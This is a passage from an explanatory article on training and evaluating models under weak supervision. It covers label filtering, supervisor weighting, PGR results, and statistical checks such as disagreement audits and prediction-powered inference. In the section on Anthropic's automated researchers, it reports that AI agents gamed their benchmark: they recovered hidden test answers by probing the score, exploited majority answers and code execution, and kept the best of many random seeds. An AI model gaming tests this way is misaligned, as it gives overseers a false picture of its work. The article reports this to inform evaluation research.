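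With a 1.8-billion-parameter supervisor and the 14-billion-parameter student, the results were as follows:

| Task | PGR, ordinary training | PGR, confidence loss | PGR, selective training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 45% | 59% | 71% |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 18% | 33% | 41% |
| Everyday reasoning about a passage | 21% | 21% | 45% |

With GPT-2 as the supervisor, selective training reached a PGR of 15% on the yes-or-no questions, where the confidence loss had produced a negative PGR. Most of the benefit came from choosing when to use the student's answers. On the everyday reasoning task, PGR fell back to 21% when that step was removed, but only to 38% when the adjustment from similar questions was removed.

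The trusted labels came from a separate set of school science questions. Lang and colleagues do not report how many they used, or how often the student fell back on a weak label. After training on these questions, the student scored 89% at separating known from unknown answers on other science questions, where 50% is guessing, but only 48% on school mathematics problems. An engineer who tests the student's self-knowledge on ordinary programming questions could therefore misjudge how well it knows security.

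### Keeping labels on which supervisors agree

When several supervisors label the same examples, their agreement can act as the filter. In *DC-W2S*, Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) used this filter to train a model that scores each step of written reasoning in biology. The questions included whether switching off one gene would affect another. The supervisors were a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which judged each step using three prompts, and several smaller models, which tried to finish the reasoning from that step.

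For each step, the team measured how much the supervisors agreed on that step and on the 20 steps most similar to it. The team then picked pieces of reasoning so that the four combinations of high or low agreement on a step and high or low agreement on its neighbours appeared about equally often.

A student trained on 100,000 of the 351,000 pieces of reasoning scored about 64.5 out of 100 on a type of cell absent from its training data, compared with 64.0 for one trained on all of them. The score, F1, combines the share of predicted effects that are real with the share of real effects the model finds. Another student received all the reasoning but only the labels with high agreement on both measures, about 62% of the total. It did nearly as well as one trained on every label.

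Using less data did not always help. When the students had to choose between answers from a different biology model, the student trained on all the data scored 70.6, and the two trained on selected data scored 68.4 and 69.7.

Chan and colleagues needed no trusted labels for individual steps, but the supervisors used the correct final answers, which the engineer doesn't have. The main supervisor was also eight times the size of the 4-billion-parameter student, so the experiment provides little evidence about a student that knows more than its supervisors. A mistake that every supervisor makes will go unnoticed, as it would in a majority vote.

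### The most accurate supervisor may not be the best one

A company with several reviewers can also choose whose labels to use. Li and Cai show that picking the most accurate reviewer can be a mistake, because a student inherits only the errors it can represent. Suppose reviewer A has an average squared error of 3, all of which the student can represent, and reviewer B has an error of 10, of which the student can represent only 1. The student would inherit an error of 3 from A or 1 from B, so B is the better teacher despite being less accurate.

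Blending the two reviewers' labels can leave the student with more error than learning from B alone. If the reviewers' errors are unrelated, the usual way to get the most accurate blend is to weight each reviewer by the inverse of their error. That gives A 77% of the weight, and the student inherits an error of 1.83. If the weights instead depend only on the errors the student can represent, A gets 25% and the inherited error falls to 0.75.

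A reviewer who makes many random mistakes could be more useful than one who makes only a few, all on long comments, if there are enough labels for the random mistakes to average out.

Unlabelled examples can't show which errors the student will inherit, so choosing the weights takes trusted labels. For linear students, with as much unlabelled data as needed and labels coded as +1 and −1, Li and Cai's theorem gives this limit:

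average extra error from imperfect weights ≤ (number of supervisors − 1) / number of trusted labels

With five reviewers and 50 trusted labels, the student's squared error would on average be at most 0.08 above that of the best blend. This limit depends on the number of reviewers, not the student's size, so a small trusted set can be more useful here than in training a filter. In a simulation with structured errors, the correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was only 0.34, compared with 0.70 when the errors were unstructured. Li and Cai leave open whether this weaker correlation also occurs with real supervisors.

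### What Anthropic's automated researchers found

By 2026, developers had many of these techniques but few reliable ways to combine them. Wen and colleagues had the nine AI agents search for better combinations. The agents reached a PGR of 0.97, compared with the 0.23 that people had reached with existing methods, such as training on only the confident labels. They worked for 800 hours in total, at a cost of about $18,000. Each agent began with a different, loosely worded research direction. A second team of nine without assigned directions soon converged on a few ideas and did less well.

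One of the best methods, with a PGR of 0.93, worked as follows:

1. Show the student each pair of chat answers in both orders. Without using any labels, search its internal activity for a signal that consistently favours the same answer whichever comes first.
2. Use the weak labels to decide which end of that signal means "better".
3. Give more weight to examples where the signal and the weak label agree, and very little to those where they disagree. Fine-tune the student once on the result.
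4. Make small random changes to the student's weights, and move towards those that make its choices more confident and more consistent when the answers swap places.
5. Repeat the process 16 times and average the predictions, leaving out the most extreme.

For the second step, the weak labels only have to be right more often than wrong to point the signal in the right direction. But a student that always prefers the answer its supervisor would prefer is also confident and consistent, so this method could find supervisor imitation instead of truth if the imitation signal is stronger.

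Another method, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how often the supervisor is wrong on different kinds of example and corrects the labels with Bayes' rule:

corrected odds = odds from the student's own preference × strength of the supervisor's label

Suppose the student thinks a change is dangerous by 3 to 1, but the engineer has marked it safe. If the change has a short comment, and the engineer marks 90% of safe changes with short comments as safe but 5% of dangerous ones, the label multiplies the odds of safety by 18, making them 6 to 1 in favour of safe. If the comment is long, and the engineer marks 90% of both kinds as safe, the label adds no information and the odds stay at 3 to 1 for dangerous. The method has to estimate these rates by comparing the labels with the student's preferences, so it would miss a habit that the student shares.

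Other successful methods selected examples whose labels matched those of similar examples, or trained first on the supervisor's most confident labels and then on all of them. The top-scoring method also worked on mathematics and, less well, on code. Another method, which relied heavily on the student's answers from before training, worked on mathematics but failed on code, where those answers were much weaker.

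The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. For mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was often correct. For code, they ran the programs to see which ones worked. Some trained with many random starting points and kept whichever scored best. They also recovered hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the PGR went up.

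Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks. They found that limiting submissions stopped the tricks only when the limit was extremely tight, at about ten over hundreds of hours. Because the agents could keep checking their scores, they describe the chat test set as essentially a validation set. The 0.97 therefore probably overstates how well the methods would do on fresh data, though the mathematics result suggests that at least one of them produced a real improvement.

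The team used the Bayesian method for the production trial on Claude Sonnet 4, although The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* says they used the top-scoring method. The Bayesian method made no measurable difference because the model's own preferences between the answers were too weak to correct the labels. If a student assigns equal probability to "safe" and "dangerous", Bayes' rule returns the supervisor's opinion unchanged. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to bring out the model's knowledge, since they only asked it to choose A or B immediately. Letting it reason first might have produced clearer preferences, but they had not tried that.

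## Checking whether the labels were enough

Once the student is trained, the engineer has to decide whether to use it or collect more labels. The easiest test is to hold back some of the engineer's own labels and count how often the student matches them, although a student can raise that score by copying the engineer's mistakes.

### Why weak labels give the wrong answer

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove how badly this can go on yes-or-no tasks. Suppose several students are right wherever the supervisor is right, and differ only in how many of the supervisor's mistakes they correct. Their match with the supervisor's labels then ranks them in exactly the reverse of the true order. With a supervisor who is 80% accurate, the scores look like this:

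| Student | True accuracy | Match with the supervisor's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Copies every mistake | 80% | 100% |
| Corrects half of them | 90% | 90% |
| Corrects all of them | 100% | 80% |

The pattern is less neat with real models, but errors in the labels still distort the ranking. When Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B's answers to the MMLU exam as the answer key, the order of the ten best models changed a great deal, even though 79% of those answers were correct.

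Human labels have the same problem. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same people whose labels trained it, because a good score shows only that the model has learned to satisfy them.

### A held-out set of trusted labels

The engineer therefore needs some trusted labels that the student never trains on. For a 95% margin of error, the number of test cases is roughly

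n = 1.96² × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / margin²

| Margin of error | If accuracy is about 80% | If accuracy is about 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 61 cases | 35 cases |
| 5 points | 246 | 138 |
| 3 points | 683 | 384 |
| 1 point | 6,147 | 3,457 |

If two specialists need a day for each change, 138 cases would take them 138 working days.

If the student makes no mistakes on n test examples, the upper limit on its true error rate, at 95% confidence, is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n. The true rate could still be about 3% after 100 examples, or nearly 6% after 50.

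The formula for n is good enough for planning, but the standard interval it comes from is unreliable in small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that this interval shrinks to zero width when a model gets everything right. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5%. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, each of which takes a line or two of code. If the student gets 45 of 50 cases right, the standard interval runs from 82% to 98% and the Wilson interval from 79% to 96%.

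All these figures assume independent cases. The engineer learns less from 50 changes across three projects than from 50 changes that each come from a different project, because a single error about how a project works may cause the student to get many of that project's changes wrong.

Overall accuracy can also hide the most important failure, which is approving dangerous changes. If 5% of changes are dangerous, a student that approves everything is 95% accurate. A random set of 138 changes would contain only about seven dangerous ones, far too few to measure how often the student catches them. To estimate that rate with a five-point margin of error, the engineer would need about 138 changes known to be dangerous.

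### Auditing the disagreements

Finding out whether the student is better than the engineer takes fewer trusted labels, because only the changes they disagree on need labels. If both give the same verdict on a change, they are both right or both wrong, so that change cannot affect the difference in their accuracy.

Suppose the student and the engineer each judge 1,000 new changes and disagree on 120. The specialists check those 120 and side with the student on 84 and the engineer on 36. Then

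difference in accuracy = (84 − 36) / 1,000 = 4.8 points

The figure is exact for these 1,000 changes, but as an estimate for future changes of the same kind it has a margin of error of about 2.1 points. If the specialists had instead labelled 120 of the 1,000 at random, only about 14 would have been disagreements, and the margin of error would have been about 6 points.

*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) calculates how many labels a disagreement audit saves in a similar decision, whether to replace a model with an updated version. Random labelling needs more labels than the audit by a factor of roughly one over the disagreement rate. In replayed tests where labels were necessary, the audit used a median of 327 labels and random labelling used 2,906.

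Some conclusions need no labels, because the difference in accuracy between the student and the engineer can't exceed the rate at which they disagree. If they disagree on 2% of changes, the student is at most two percentage points more accurate than the engineer.

The audit has three weaknesses. It does not measure the student's accuracy, and it misses every mistake that the student shares with the engineer. Suppose the engineer is wrong on 200 of the 1,000 changes. The student has corrected 84 of those mistakes and added 36 of its own, so it still shares 116, all among the 880 changes that nobody checked. A random sample of 50 of those 880 would contain about seven. If the specialists find exactly seven, the student's estimated accuracy is

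(84 + 880 × 43/50) / 1,000 = 84%

with a margin of eight or nine points. This small extra sample is the most direct check for copied mistakes, and an audit should always include one.

Whether the labels were enough also depends on the measure. People who look for rare dangers often prefer F1, which penalises both false alarms and missed dangers. In *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings*, Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026) show that labelling the items on which two classifiers disagree can fail to reveal which has the better F1 score. In their example, the classifiers disagree on three items out of ten. The first flags all three, the second flags none, and one of the three is truly positive. Both classifiers flag three of the other items and pass the remaining four. Three of these seven items are also positive. If both classifiers passed those three, the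 first has the better F1 score, 0.20 against 0. If both flagged them, the second does, 0.86 against 0.80. Across 3,200 pairs of classifiers with 500 items each, it took about 75 labels on average, 55 of them on disagreements, to guarantee a choice within 0.01 of the better F1 score.

Disagreements are also unusually hard cases, so the student's 84 out of 120 does not estimate its accuracy on ordinary changes. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a dataset about who is speaking in a text, took many of its items from cases where Claude 3.7 Sonnet disagreed with the existing labels, and it advises caution about Claude's own scores on them. Its main annotators did not see any model's answers while labelling. The specialists should likewise not know which verdict came from the student.

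### Testing for the supervisor's known mistakes

A random test set may contain few examples of the engineer's worst habit, so the engineer should also test for it deliberately. The specialists could supply 20 new changes that they know to be dangerous, and the engineer could present each one twice, once with a short comment and once with a long, confident one. The student would then give 40 verdicts, which need only 20 trusted labels to check. Comparing the two versions shows whether the student relies on the comments, and the trusted labels show whether it catches the dangerous changes.

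| Approved with short comments | Approved with long comments | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 20 | 2 of 20 | The student judges the code |
| 2 of 20 | 17 of 20 | The student has copied the habit |
| 14 of 20 | 15 of 20 | The student misses these holes whatever the comment |

The test should include some safe changes, or a student that flags everything will pass. Even if the student catches all 20 dangerous changes, its true failure rate could be as high as 14%.

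The engineer can use the same method to test for any other rival rule they suspect, but passing one test is weak evidence that the model will pass the next. Canavan and colleagues added misleading features to school mathematics solutions and tested methods that use no labels or only easy ones. When the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with one of the solutions, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Extra punctuation mostly lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. An engineer who tested only for punctuation would have missed the larger drop. The engineer still needs the random sample of agreed cases to catch habits that nobody tested for.

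### Learning curves as a stopping test

A good score shows that the labels were enough. If the score is poor, the engineer can check whether more labels would help by repeating the first step's learning curve with 6, 12, 25 and 50 labels, using several random draws at each of the smaller sizes. Because there are only 50 labels in total, every run at that size uses the same set, so the results will vary less than they would with fresh labels each time.

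The gain from one training-set size to the next is often smaller than the noise in the test. Suppose the students trained on 25 and 50 labels disagree on 10% of cases. With 50 test cases, the margin of error on the difference in their scores is about 9 points, too wide to detect a real gain of three points. Reducing the margin to three points takes about 430 test cases, but the specialists would have to label only the roughly 43 on which the two students disagree.

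Plotting a second curve, the student's match with held-out weak labels, shows what kind of learning is going on:

| Match with weak labels | Trusted accuracy | What is probably happening |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | The labels still help |
| Rising | Flat or falling | The student is learning the supervisor's mistakes |
| Flat | Flat | The student has learned what it can from these labels |

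If the model quickly fits the training labels but its trusted accuracy barely improves, that again suggests memorisation, as it did when Llama's reward saturated early in the experiments by Rahman and colleagues. If results vary widely between draws of the same size, the choice of examples matters a great deal, and the engineer's 50 may have been lucky or unlucky.

Even a flat curve does not rule out later gains, since Llama generalised well only with 512 problems or more.

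### Adding cheap judgements to a few trusted labels

If trusted labels are too expensive, another model can judge the student's answers, and a few trusted labels can correct that judge. In prediction-powered inference (PPI), the basic estimate is

accuracy = (judge's average score on many unlabelled cases) + (average of trusted score − judge's score on a few trusted cases)

Suppose a judge model approves 92% of the student's verdicts on 5,000 changes. On 50 other changes, the judge approves 90% of the verdicts and specialists approve 82% of the same verdicts. The judge's approval rate is 8 points too high on those 50, so subtracting 8 points from 92% gives an estimate of 84% for the 5,000. This correction removes the judge's bias on average, whatever its cause.

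How much this saves depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's scores and the trusted ones. At best, each trusted label is worth 1/(1 − ρ²) labels. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, this factor is at most 2, however many judgements it makes. Fifty trusted labels would be worth 100 at most. This limit applies directly to weak supervision, where the student is meant to be better than any available judge. In their tests on MMLU, the factor went above 2 only when leading models judged a much weaker one.

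A judge that often agrees with people may not save any labels. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with people 68.34% of the time about which of two chatbot answers was better, but that rate alone doesn't determine how useful GPT-5.2 would be as a judge. For example, if a student is 90% accurate, a judge that approves every answer agrees with the specialists 90% of the time and saves no labels.

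Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a different correction, based on the judge's two error rates:

accuracy = (share approved + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of right answers that the judge approves, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Take a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, and a student that is 80% accurate. With unlimited cheap judgements, the formulas in the two papers give these requirements for a margin of five points:

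| Method | Trusted labels needed |
|---|---|
| Trusted labels alone | 246 |
| PPI | about 163 |
| Correction by error rates | about 470 |

With this judge, correcting by error rates is worse than having no judge, because the specialists spend their time measuring the judge. The correction's advantage is that it still works when the share of right answers differs between the trusted cases and the cases of interest, provided the judge's error rates are the same in both. Those rates would probably differ if the labels came from a disagreement audit, since judges are likely to err more on hard cases. PPI also has trouble with such labels. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work on PPI for evaluation assumes a sampling plan that does not depend on earlier results.

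PPI can also compare two students. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) shows that the share of human labels saved is about the square of the correlation between the judge's score differences and the human score differences, so a correlation of 0.6 saves about 36% of the labels. The paper tests this on machine translation and also provides a test for samples too small for the usual approximations. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) adds that human ratings are most useful for the kinds of case where the model's ratings predict them poorly.

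### When there are no trusted labels

On some tasks, even the specialists can't tell which answers are right. The engineer can still check whether the student's verdicts are consistent. If it classifies a change as safe, then classifies the same change as dangerous after someone renames the variables, one of the verdicts must be wrong. If 10% of such pairs conflict, at least 5% of the verdicts are wrong.

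The check can show that there were too few labels, but not that there were enough, because a student can be consistently wrong. In a study by Wen and colleagues, people who guessed which blog post a man had written were often wrong, even though their labels were perfectly consistent.

Some methods use consistency to find the answers, by searching for a set of labels, or a signal inside the model, that gives opposite answers to a statement and its negation. Many features besides truth have this property. Wen and colleagues built a task in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, but told the model only to pick the better poem. Their label-free method did no better than chance, since the model's idea of a good poem had nothing to do with mentioning the sun.

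Canavan and colleagues found the same weakness on more realistic data. When they asked which comments were sexually explicit, nearly every method produced labels that matched toxicity about as well as they matched explicitness, or better. They also mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. Some methods ranked right solutions above wrong ones more than 80% of the time, but every method produced about as much confidence on the opinions as on the mathematics. The engineer therefore can't use the student's confidence to identify questions the student can't answer.

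Training a model for consistency or confidence makes it worse. When Rahman and colleagues rewarded models for being certain of their own answers, performance collapsed in every setting they tried.

Another option is to test the student on an easier task that people can mark. A good result shows that the student can do the easier task, but it may not be able to do the harder one. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on number comparisons, and it worked much better on computer commands with the larger Llama model than with the smaller one. Only labelled commands could reveal the difference. The researchers warn that without such labels, a failure may go unnoticed until it becomes a catastrophe.

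*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) proposes having models attack each other's answers and ranking the models by the results. If another model writes a working exploit for a code change, that shows the change is dangerous, and the engineer has a trusted label without needing a specialist. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that the change is safe, and a ranking does not show whether the best model is good enough.

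### When to stop, and what to buy next

Before testing, the engineer should write down the lowest acceptable accuracy and the highest acceptable rate of approving dangerous changes. The labels were enough if the whole confidence interval meets both limits on fresh trusted cases, the sample of agreed cases contains few shared mistakes, and the deliberate tests reveal no copied habit. If the student falls short, the pattern of evidence suggests what to do:

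| Evidence | What to buy |
|---|---|
| Trusted accuracy is still rising at 50 labels, and the remaining mistakes don't resemble the engineer's | More labels of the same kind |
| The match with the engineer's labels rises while trusted accuracy stalls, or the agreed cases contain many shared mistakes | Better labels, starting with the kind of change the engineer misjudges |
| Results vary widely between draws, or the student fails on a kind of change that the training set barely covers | Different examples, chosen to separate the rules that still fit |
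| Accuracy stays flat even when the training labels are trusted ones | A model with better preparation, not more labels |
| There are no trusted test cases | Trusted labels for testing, before any more for training |

The engineer should not test after every purchase of labels and stop at the first good result. If a single test has a 5% chance of a false pass, the chance of at least one false pass in five tests is well above 10%. The engineer needs either fresh test cases for each decision or a method that allows for repeated testing, such as the one Balachandran uses for model updates.

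Several rows can apply at once. If the student is improving but has also begun to copy the engineer's habit, better labels should come first.
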